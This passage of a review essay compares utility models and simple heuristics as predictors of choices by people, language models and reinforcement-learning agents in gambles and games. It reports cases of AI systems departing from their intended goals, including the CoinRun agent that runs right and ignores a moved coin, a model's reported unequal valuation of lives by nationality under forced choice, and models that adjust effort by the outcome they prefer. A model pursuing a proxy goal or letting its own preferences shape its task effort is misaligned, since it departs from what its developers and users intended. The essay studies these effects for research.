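A decision tree trained on features of each option reached 77% accuracy. Fudenberg and Liang looked at the nine games that the tree predicted correctly and level 1 did not, including the worked example above. In each, people preferred an option with a slightly lower average payoff but less variation. Fudenberg and Liang therefore replaced each payoff u with u^α, as in a curved utility function. With α = 0.625, the transformed payoffs in the worked example add up to 27.0 for A and 28.8 for B, so level 1 picks B. This change raised level 1's accuracy to 79%, slightly above the tree's. Curved payoffs had also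 separated the better models from the worse ones in the comparison of 58 models of risky choice.

To find where the improved rule fails, they trained a program to predict how often people would follow it. They generated games at random and kept 200 in which the program predicted that fewer than half of people would follow the rule. They also tested 200 random games without this filter.

| Rule | Laboratory games | Random games | Games chosen against level 1 | All games |
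|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | 42% | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Equilibrium that is best for both players | 38% | | 65% | 56% |
| Level 1 | 72% | 87% | 36% | 64% |
| Level 1 with curved payoffs | 79% | 92% | 38% | 68% |
| Hybrid of the second and fourth rules | 82% | | | 79% |

The second rule predicts the equilibrium that gives both players more than any other equilibrium does, and guesses if there is none. In one of the filtered games, 72% of people chose an option whose equilibrium gives both players 90 points, even though another option had a slightly higher average payoff (57 against 55). This choice is consistent with equilibrium play, but 90 is also the highest payoff in the game for either player, so people who went for the largest number or the largest joint payoff would have made the same choice.

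The hybrid uses features of a game to choose between its two rules. At least one of the rules was right in 445 of the 486 games (92%), so a better way of choosing could improve on the hybrid's 79%. As with gambles, the ranking of the models depends on the problems. Curved level 1's 38% comes from games that the researchers selected to make it fail, and its 92% comes from random games, which tend to be strategically simple.

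### What does the noise parameter buy?

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two options per player for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025). They score predictions by *completeness*, which is 0% for predicting that half of people will choose each option and 100% for predicting as well as a neural network trained on the choices. All scores are for games not used in fitting.

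| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with noise | 77.5% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion and belief errors | 86% |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and belief errors | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with noise that varies by game | 96% |

Adding a single noise parameter raises equilibrium's score from 24% to 76.5%. Much of this gain could come from making less extreme predictions. Suppose 80% of people make the equilibrium choice in three games and 20% do in a fourth. Predicting 100% every time gives an average squared error of 0.19, worse than the 0.09 from predicting 50%. Predicting 65% every time lowers the error to about 0.07, even though it favors the same option in each game as predicting 100%. In Zhu's data, ordinary equilibrium also did worse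 than predicting 50%, with a squared error of 0.163 against 0.088.

Level 1 with noise, which assumes that the opponent chooses at random, predicts as well as quantal response equilibrium. In these games, then, assuming that players correctly anticipate each other adds little to prediction. The improved version of quantal response equilibrium reaches 86% partly by dropping this assumption and letting players misjudge how noisy their opponents are, so it is hard to count its success as evidence for equilibrium.

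The best models let the amount of noise depend on the game, which captures differences that a fixed λ misses. People chose more consistently when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff, and less consistently when payoffs varied a lot or favored one player. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into a complexity index. In 500 new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices when the index was higher, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

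### Combining the models

Averaging the predictions of several models improves accuracy, as it does for risky choice. Huang and Golman (2024), in *The collective wisdom of behavioral game theory*, fitted seven models to each person's choices in all but one game, predicted the remaining choice, and repeated this for every game. They averaged the predictions, giving more weight to accurate models and less to models that made the same errors as others. In all three data sets, the weighted average had a lower error than any single model, although its lead over the best one was not always statistically significant.

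Equilibrium got no weight. Neither did quantal response equilibrium, partly because its predictions were so similar to those of another model in which people are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more. That other model got about a fifth of the weight in one data set, even though on its own it predicted worse there than random guessing. About half to three-quarters of the weight went to the *dual accumulator* model, which Golman helped develop. In this model, people alternately imagine what the opponent might do and what they might do themselves, and evidence for each option builds up.

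### Which rule earns the most?

A rule that predicts people well may still earn them little. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020), in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, simulated ten ways of playing against each other and compared their earnings. The ten were equilibrium, random choice and eight simpler rules, including levels 1 to 3, maximin and the largest joint payoff. The games had two to 20 options per player, and as many as 80% of the payoffs could be missing. The simulated players filled the gaps with estimates based on the payoffs they could see.

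The simple rules did well overall and held up better than equilibrium across different mixes of opponents. Level 1 did especially well, even though it ignores the opponent's payoffs. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development adds on a companion page that level 1 and dominance-1 stayed competitive against a wide range of opponents, while equilibrium did well only when most opponents behaved as it assumes. The rules that earned more in the simulations were also generally the ones people use more often in experiments.

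This supports the idea that people use rules that suit their environment, but the result depends on the simulated environment being realistic. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig drew their payoffs at random, and random games were also the ones in which Fudenberg and Liang found level 1 most accurate. In other games, ignoring the opponent can lose a player many points. For example, against the people who played the game at the start of this section, A would have earned about 23 points on average and B about 45.

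### When equilibrium predicts well

Equilibrium predicts play better when people have studied it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues taught one group of students how to find an equilibrium and paid them only for identifying it. These students identified it about 90% of the time, even in games where untrained students chose it less often than they would have by choosing at random. The games were therefore not too hard for trained students, although more students failed the entry test for the trained group. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, equilibrium also predicted play unusually well in an experiment with senior finance and accounting students.

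People may also converge on the equilibrium when they repeatedly play a game of pure conflict against the same opponent, depending on the game and on how they learn. Iriberri and Garcia-Pola note in *Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games* that naive rules often describe first choices better than equilibrium does, and that learning models successfully describe how people adjust after feedback.

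A simple learning rule is enough to reach equilibrium in the game above. Suppose everyone starts at level 1 and picks A, then always chooses the best reply to the previous round. They all switch to B in the second round and stay there. Equilibrium is then a good as-if model of experienced players, because it predicts their choices even though they never work it out. But in rock-paper-scissors the same rule keeps players switching moves, because the best reply changes every round.

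## Language models choosing between gambles

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They can calculate expected values, which people rarely do, so a utility model might describe how they choose as well as what they choose. *Conversational models* answer more directly. When the probabilities and payoffs are stated, the best predictor of a reasoning model's choice so far is expected value, with no fitted parameters. No simple predictor works as well for conversational models, because their answers depend on details such as which option comes first.

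### Three pairs of gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides the main evidence. It compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States, using only three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version. The table shows what three theories predict for the gain versions. The CPT predictions use Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters.

| Pair | Expected value | CPT | Priority heuristic |
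|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100, or 34% chance of 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for sure | 5,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7, or 20% chance of 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

When the outcomes are losses, all three theories predict the opposite choice in every pair. The priority heuristic's prediction differs from expected value's only in the second pair and from CPT's only in the third.

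Each language model answered 324 versions of these questions, ten times each. The versions varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some versions gave the probabilities, while others showed only a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option.

Ge and colleagues measured how similar two decision makers are by correlating, across questions, how often each picks a given option. The leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a chooser who always maximizes expected value. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers class as conversational, had correlations below 0.5 with that chooser. People had a correlation of 0.14 with it, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.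 No leading model chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose correlation with people was 0.42.

The researchers then fitted a version of CPT with four parameters: an exponent for payoffs, a curve for probabilities, and separate measures of consistency for gains and losses. They scored it on held-out data.

| | Reasoning models | Conversational models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
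| Correlation with CPT's predictions, stated probabilities | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Correlation, payoff histories | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Squared error, stated probabilities | 0.001 to 0.014 | 0.015 to 0.053 | 0.004 |
| Squared error, payoff histories | 0.009 to 0.025 | 0.047 to 0.106 | 0.022 |

Squared errors of 0.001 and 0.05 correspond to typical misses of about 3 and 22 percentage points.

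Despite this apparent success, CPT's parameters add nothing beyond expected value for the best reasoning models. For GPT-5.1 with stated probabilities, the fitted exponent was 0.87 and the probability parameter 0.81, close to the values for people. For the open model Olmo-3-32B-Think, they were 1.33 and 1.16, which would normally suggest a taste for risk. Yet with either set of parameters, CPT predicts the option with the higher expected value in all six described problems, just as it does with both parameters set to 1, which is plain expected value. The study's 95% interval for GPT-5.1's exponent, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes the estimate of 0.87, so two quite different sets of parameters evidently fit the same choices.

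The near-perfect fit counts against the priority heuristic. A model that followed the heuristic would take the sure 3,500 over the 80% chance of 5,000, and its choices on the six described problems would correlate only 0.33 with expected value. For a model that followed CPT with the 1992 parameters, the correlation would be −0.33. GPT-5.1's choices match neither prediction. But the choice between 3,500 and the chance of 5,000 is only one pair of gambles, and the ratio of its expected values is only 1.14, which is in the range where the heuristic predicted people best.

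### What changes the answers

Conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. They were also less consistent than people between gains and losses. Reasoning models were nearly unaffected by either change. A theory that uses only payoffs and probabilities can't predict an effect of order, whatever its parameters, so neither CPT nor the priority heuristic can fully account for how conversational models choose.

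Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models toward expected value, often more than asking for a mathematical explanation did. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without training in mathematical reasoning may write more when asked for a mathematical explanation without calculating any better. Unlike most of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 became less like an expected-value maximizer with either kind of explanation.

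Every leading model moved away from expected value when a history of payoffs replaced the stated probabilities. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones, which became more similar to people and to one another. People's choices instead moved closer to expected value with histories, and their fitted exponent and probability parameter rose to 0.98 and 0.92. A history hides the probabilities, so a model has to count payoffs before it can calculate expected value. Longer histories brought many of the models closer to expected value, so losing track of the text is unlikely to explain the shift.

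Comparisons between related open models suggest that training separates the two groups. Qwen2.5-7B comes in a general version and a version trained for mathematics. With stated probabilities, the correlation between CPT's predictions and the model's choices was 0.64 for the general version and 1.00 for the mathematics version. In the Olmo 3 models, whose developers also published intermediate versions, the difference appears after the first stage of later training, in which a model imitates example answers. The stages after that, which use preferences and rewards, had no systematic effect.

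These comparisons change the training and the length of the reasoning together. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) instead varied how much the same model reasoned. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The researchers split each player's shortfall from the best possible strategy into two parts, one from pressing uninformative buttons and one from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. In the eight models they tested with both more and less reasoning, more reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from uninformative presses by 3.0. It therefore mostly helped the models use evidence they already had. Described gambles supply all their evidence at the start, which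 may be why reasoning models do so well on them.

### Why other studies reached different conclusions

Two studies seem to contradict each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reported that language models often outperformed people and came close to optimal play. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found that language models take more risks when a problem is described as a loss, as prospect theory predicts.

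Li and colleagues tested five models, but only two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025. In one task, the player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bets part of a stake on the color of the box that hides a coin. Both newer models almost always picked the more common color and bet around 90% of the maximum allowed, whether the split was 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. They earned more than the human participants and came closest to the researchers' optimal strategy.

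If a correct guess wins the amount bet and a wrong one loses it, each point bet on a 60% chance gains 0.2 points on average. Someone who only wants the highest expected score should bet the maximum every time. People bet small amounts when the split was close and much larger amounts when it was lopsided. This makes sense for someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, who should bet 20% of their points at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1. The models' higher scores reflect a different attitude to risk as well as better judgment.

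The result also doesn't show how the models chose their bets. The heuristic "pick the more common color and bet nearly everything" ignores the exact odds but produces almost the same bets as a full calculation. Good performance in this game therefore supports a utility model and a simple rule equally.

The same study used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from experience which of four decks pay best in the long run. Expected value predicts that a player will choose one of the two good decks, but it doesn't predict which, because both have the same expected return. One has frequent small penalties and the other has rare large ones. By the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from both. Both newer models preferred the deck with frequent small penalties, and the three older models preferred the one with rare large penalties.

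Every problem in Payne's experiment was a tie of this kind, with a choice between a sure gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points. All three have an expected value of 0.5, so any choice is compatible with maximizing expected value. The problems were stories about sports, business, careers and international crises, told either as a chance to gain something or as a threat of losing it. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version, so the largest possible effect was 2.

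| Model | Championship game | Career change | Business merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | +1.64 | −0.48 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.80 | −0.56 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | +1.68 | −0.60 | −0.24 |

The championship result fits prospect theory, the career result is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and the merger story made little difference. Payne concludes that the models picked up attitudes to risk from the language of each kind of story. The stories affected reasoning models at least as much as the others. When o3 was given the same problem in purely mathematical form, it answered in all 200 trials that the options were equal. When Payne made it choose, it took the sure option every time, for both gains and losses.

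I don't think the championship story is a clean test of prospect theory. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left, while in the gain version the score is tied. A coach who is far behind has good reason to gamble, because losing by 16 is no worse than losing by 15. A model that maximizes the chance of winning could therefore take more risks when behind without weighting losses more than gains. The options don't quite support that reasoning, since even the boldest play affects only two points, but GPT-4o, an older model in the study, cited a comeback as its reason for taking the biggest risk.

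Researchers can also tell a model not to calculate. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted prospect theory to seven models' choices in 35 pairs of lotteries, asking about each pair 256 times. Prospect theory fell short of their minimum standard of fit for two models, both from 2024. They told the newest of the other five, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reason step by step but not to calculate expected values, because they wanted quick, intuitive answers like those in experiments with people. The results therefore can't show how such models choose without that instruction.

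Even then, the fitted parameters were not very close to those of people. GPT-5 Mini's loss-aversion factor was 4.0, compared with 2.6 in the human study that supplied the lotteries. Its probability curve gave a 10% chance a weight of about 0.1%, whereas people usually give small chances too much weight. The researchers also left out the parameter θ, which sets how closely choices follow the scores, so some of the poor fits may be due to that omission rather than to prospect theory itself.

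Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", after measuring the probability each model assigned to each phrase. Loss aversion and probability weighting still changed for most models. Parameters that change with the wording are a poor guide to how a model will behave in conversations with patients or investors, who seldom give exact odds.

Most of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from what each one let a model calculate and whether the result favored one option. Reasoning models follow expected value when the numbers are given and one option's expected value is higher. When the expected values are equal, or the prompt forbids the calculation, the story or the wording has more influence on the choice.

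### One utility function for everything

Other researchers fit utilities to preferences among states of the world instead of gambles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and made them pick the one they preferred. They then gave each outcome x a utility with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of preferring x to y is

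P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

The utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, and preference cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the main result has held up in newer ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. On pairs they hadn't used for fitting, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome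 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and topic.

That accuracy is impressive, but it supports a weaker claim than expected utility. The method gives every outcome its own adjustable number, so it can represent any consistent ranking, whatever rule produced it. For example, a model might follow a lexicographic rule, always choosing to save more lives and using the country only to break ties. Fitted utilities would reproduce those choices perfectly. The high accuracy is mainly evidence against rules that produce cycles or depend on how the options are presented.

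A stricter test is whether a gamble's utility equals the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. They haven't compared this result with a heuristic's predictions for the same gambles.

Critics object mainly to making the models choose. When the older models had no clear preference, they often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference. They average over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as having a 50–50 preference. Averaging made the utilities better at predicting held-out preferences. This is a reasonable way to measure a preference, but the letter a model favors is a better guide than the utilities to its next answer on one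 of these questions.

Forced choices can also make a weak preference look like a strong one. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with a rating scale. GPT-4o again ranked some countries' lives above others when the scale had no neutral point, but it consistently valued them equally when a neutral point was added. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values. Across models, the share of responses that used one of those two answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. A utility function can represent "equal" by giving two outcomes the same score, but "depends" is harder to represent because it suggests that the ranking would change with details the question left out.

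Utilities measured in dollars have to satisfy further conditions. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested relations like this one in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the answers. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict the fits to a model's own choices, but they do suggest that a model that ranks outcomes consistently won't necessarily assign them consistent dollar amounts.

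Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. They had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the work without knowing the prize. Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes an even split). The models could have done better, since telling them that the competition was important and that they had to perform well raised the win rate to 76.8%. They also seem to have taken the prize into account, because they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

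A utility function fitted to a model's stated preferences predicts its other stated preferences very well, but so far it doesn't predict how hard the model will work to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

### The contest nobody has run

No published study seems to have tested whether take-the-best, tallying or the priority heuristic predicts a general-purpose language model's choices better than utility models do. The closest is the automated search that Jagadish and colleagues ran on Centaur's choices, starting from take-the-best and tallying. But Centaur imitates human participants, so its choices are mainly evidence about people.

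Such a contest would be easy to run. It could start with Birnbaum's choices between a risky gamble on $95 or $5 and a safe one on $55 or $20. The priority heuristic always predicts the safe gamble. Expected value predicts a switch to the risky one when the chance of the higher prize passes 27%, and CPT with the 1992 parameters predicts the switch at about 30%. Ge's choice between 3,500 for sure and an 80% chance of 5,000 would then separate expected value from CPT.

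Two questions could distinguish between the rules for judging from cues. Suppose five experts each recommend one of two products, and the experts are right 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 55% of the time. Weighted addition here weights each recommendation by the logarithm of the expert's odds of being right.

| Who recommends product A | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best expert | A | B | B |
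| The best two experts | A | B | A |

The contest should use many such problems with new numbers, including some drawn at random, and score every theory out of sample. It should also let the heuristics make more mistakes on close choices. Tallying already does this in the programs that Jagadish and colleagues wrote for their experiments with people, where a 3-to-2 split produces less certain answers than a 5-to-0 split. Researchers would also have to vary the order of the options and include position as a predictor, or every theory would predict conversational models' choices poorly.

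Language models have a major advantage as participants, because a researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times, starting afresh each time. The researcher can then measure the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, which the 58-model study of people lacked.

A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces its answer, as Guiomar and colleagues note, so finding out how it decides would take another experiment. Researchers could hide the numbers, let the model request them one at a time, and charge it for each one, as Krueger and colleagues did with people. A model that uses take-the-best should usually stop requesting numbers sooner than one that uses weighted addition.

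## Trained agents in games and control tasks

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to a higher score, called the reward. The obvious prediction is that such an agent will maximize its reward, and the rival predictions are that it will play an equilibrium or follow a simple rule. Maximizing reward and playing an equilibrium differ whenever an opponent is predictable. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, but paper earns more against someone who always plays rock.

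When a language model plays a game described in a prompt, "reward" usually means the points in that game. Its training may have rewarded quite different things, so it may not try to maximize the points.

### How GPT-4 reacted to one defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that single defection. Its play fits *grim trigger*, the rule of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever.

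The table shows what four rules would earn against this program, using the payoffs from the earlier example ($3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $5 for the defector and nothing for the cooperator if only one defects).

| Rule | First three moves | Total for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect, defect, defect | $46 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate, defect, defect | $45 |
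| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, defect, cooperate | $29 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | $27 |

Always defecting is both the equilibrium and the highest-earning strategy here, and grim trigger differs from it only in the first move, so GPT-4's choices hardly distinguish the three predictions. Changing the prompt was more informative. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, as a maximizer would. When they added a sentence saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3, and tit-for-tat became the rule that described it best.

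GPT-4 did worse in the *battle of the sexes*, where both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a program that alternated, even though it could predict the program's moves. A maximizer would have matched the move it expected. GPT-4 did better when the researchers made it state its prediction before choosing. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found a similar gap between beliefs and choices in people.

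### Tit-for-tat, grim trigger or foresight?

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 later models on 38 games. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
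| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | |

Short rules describe the first three models fairly well. Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, because the Gemini models cooperated even less often after a defection. But both rules predict no cooperation in the round after a defection, so these percentages don't show which rule fits a model better. The rules differ when an opponent defects and later returns to cooperating, because tit-for-tat then cooperates again while grim trigger keeps defecting.

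The last round is more informative. The models knew that the game would end after round 10, so the equilibrium is to defect throughout. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. A maximizer playing against tit-for-tat would produce that drop, but neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger would. With the payoffs above, cooperating nine times and then defecting against tit-for-tat earns $32, compared with $30 for always cooperating and $14 for always defecting.

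Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, since it often cooperated in round 10, the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. Ordinary tit-for-tat would also explain this, because it cooperates in round 10 with anyone who cooperated in round 9. The model's cooperation rate fell from nearly 100% in the first round, possibly because some opponents had defected by the last.

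Ten rounds of a game are often too few to identify the rule a player is using. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares each ten-round game with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Several rules often match the same game exactly. If both players cooperate in every round, for example, only "always defect" is ruled out. The study therefore treats a match as a sign that the model's play resembles the rule, not that the model uses it.

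### Programs that predict the next move

A stricter test uses the rule to predict new games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this for rock-paper-scissors. The data came from 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 bots with exploitable patterns, and from matching games played by four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. A system called AlphaEvolve used half the games to search for short programs that predicted each player's next move, much as AutoCog did for choices between products. The researchers then tested the programs on the other half.

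Every fitted model predicted the moves of people and of all four language models better than equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one third. The simple program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned a typical probability of 0.49 to the moves Gemini actually made. The AlphaEvolve programs also predicted better than a standard learning model from behavioral game theory, and at least as well as a neural network.

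All the simple programs learn which moves have paid off and also forecast the opponent's next move. The one for people tracks only how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the Gemini models track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 takes the opponent's last two moves into account. Suppose a bot usually goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It plays all three equally often, so overall frequencies are useless for predicting it, but a player who tracks transitions can beat it most of the time. (The program for people can still learn such patterns more slowly through the payoffs.)

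These programs are heuristics because they ignore most of the history, but they also choose good replies to a forecast. Their success against the equilibrium model is weak evidence about whether players maximize, since a maximizer wouldn't play at random against a predictable bot either. Wang and colleagues didn't include a fairer rival, a learner that makes the best possible use of the whole history. Their results suggest that it would have predicted Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 well against the simpler bots, where both soon played nearly optimally. It would probably have predicted play against the most complex fixed-pattern bot less well, because every player won at about the rate expected by chance even though that bot's pattern was just as exploitable.

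### Working out the equilibrium and then ignoring it

Some current models can calculate an equilibrium and still not play it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models a game in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. With a base prize of $10 and the largest bonus, the payoffs to Row and Column are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
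|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must leave the other player indifferent between their two moves. Row therefore plays Top half the time, however large the $80 prize is, and Column plays Left one time in eight. A level-1 Row player, who assumes Column plays at random, would expect $45 from Top and $15 from Bottom, and would always play Top.

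When they reasoned before answering, all six models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of games with the large prize. People in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time. So level 1 predicts Row's play very well and equilibrium doesn't. Level 1 can't predict Column's play, because Column's two options have the same average payoff. The models also behaved less alike in that role.

Foster read a sample of the models' written reasoning. In all 16 sampled replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single choice. This can be rational for a player who expects an equilibrium opponent, because Top and Bottom are both worth $18.75 if Column plays Left one time in eight. But if Column learns that Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and hold Row to $10.

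The models also randomized poorly when Foster told them which probabilities to use. When the models used reasoning and the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the likelier option, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 answers. A random-number tool largely fixed this. In the game, however, some models didn't use the tool when it mattered. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of games without a bonus for Top, but in only 7% of games with one.

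When Top carried no bonus, the models without the tool nearly always picked the option listed first in the prompt. Averaged over both orders, their choices look like a 50–50 mixture. The same order bias could partly explain Affonso's finding that models approximate equilibrium in matching pennies, because that study also varied the order of the options.

### The coin at the end of the level

A simple rule can predict a reinforcement-learning agent's behavior better than its reward does. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and it got good at reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the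 right end.

| Prediction | Coin at the right end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the training reward | Goes to the right end | Goes to the coin |
| Follows the rule "go right" | Goes to the right end | Goes to the right end |
| Maximizes a reward for reaching the right end | Goes to the right end | Goes to the right end |

The agent's behavior when the coin is moved refutes the first prediction but can't distinguish between the other two. *CoinRun* (2023) explicitly defines the second reward as 1 point when the agent first reaches the right side of the level. This reward and the real one are identical on the training levels, so no amount of training on them could favor one over the other.

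A utility model with the right goal can therefore predict what the agent does. But a researcher who picks the goal after watching the agent has fitted the model to the agent's behavior, just as a researcher can do by picking a rule from a toolbox. The comparison with the real reward is fairer because that reward was known before the test.

A level where the agent has to go left to get around a wall could distinguish the rule from the goal. An agent that only moves right would get stuck, while one that plans a route to the right end would turn back. The existing evidence slightly favors the rule. In the 2023 study, the trained agent did only 3.63% better than a program that moved right and jumped at random, and avoiding monsters and lava could account for that difference. The agent also kept jumping against the right wall after reaching it, with the coin visible behind it, even though it had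 already earned everything the second reward offers.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Rules and plans inside networks

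Researchers can look inside the network for the difference between a rule and a goal. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure. One unit, for example, makes answers between 4 and 6 more likely. If one such rule raised the likelihood of answers in the sixties and another raised the likelihood of answers ending in 3, together they would pick out 63 without either one performing addition.

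Many partial rules contribute to each answer, so the method is closer to tallying than to take-the-best, and together the rules may use all the information that each one leaves out. Where the rules cover a problem well, they give the same answers as a proper algorithm. "Calculates correctly" then predicts the model's answers well as an as-if model, and its predictions should differ from those of the rule-based account mainly on problems that the rules cover badly.

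Agents trained to play Sokoban provide evidence of planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The version in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. An agent that followed a rule such as "push the nearest box toward the nearest target" would often get stuck.

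The agents in these studies are *model-free*, meaning that nobody gave them a simulator of the game to search with. Even so, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) finds that the network represents where it will move the boxes, and that this plan influences what it does. The network refines the plan over time. Extra computing steps before a move help it solve more puzzles, because they keep it from making a greedy move before the plan has settled. The agent sometimes paces back and forth, which gives it more computing steps.

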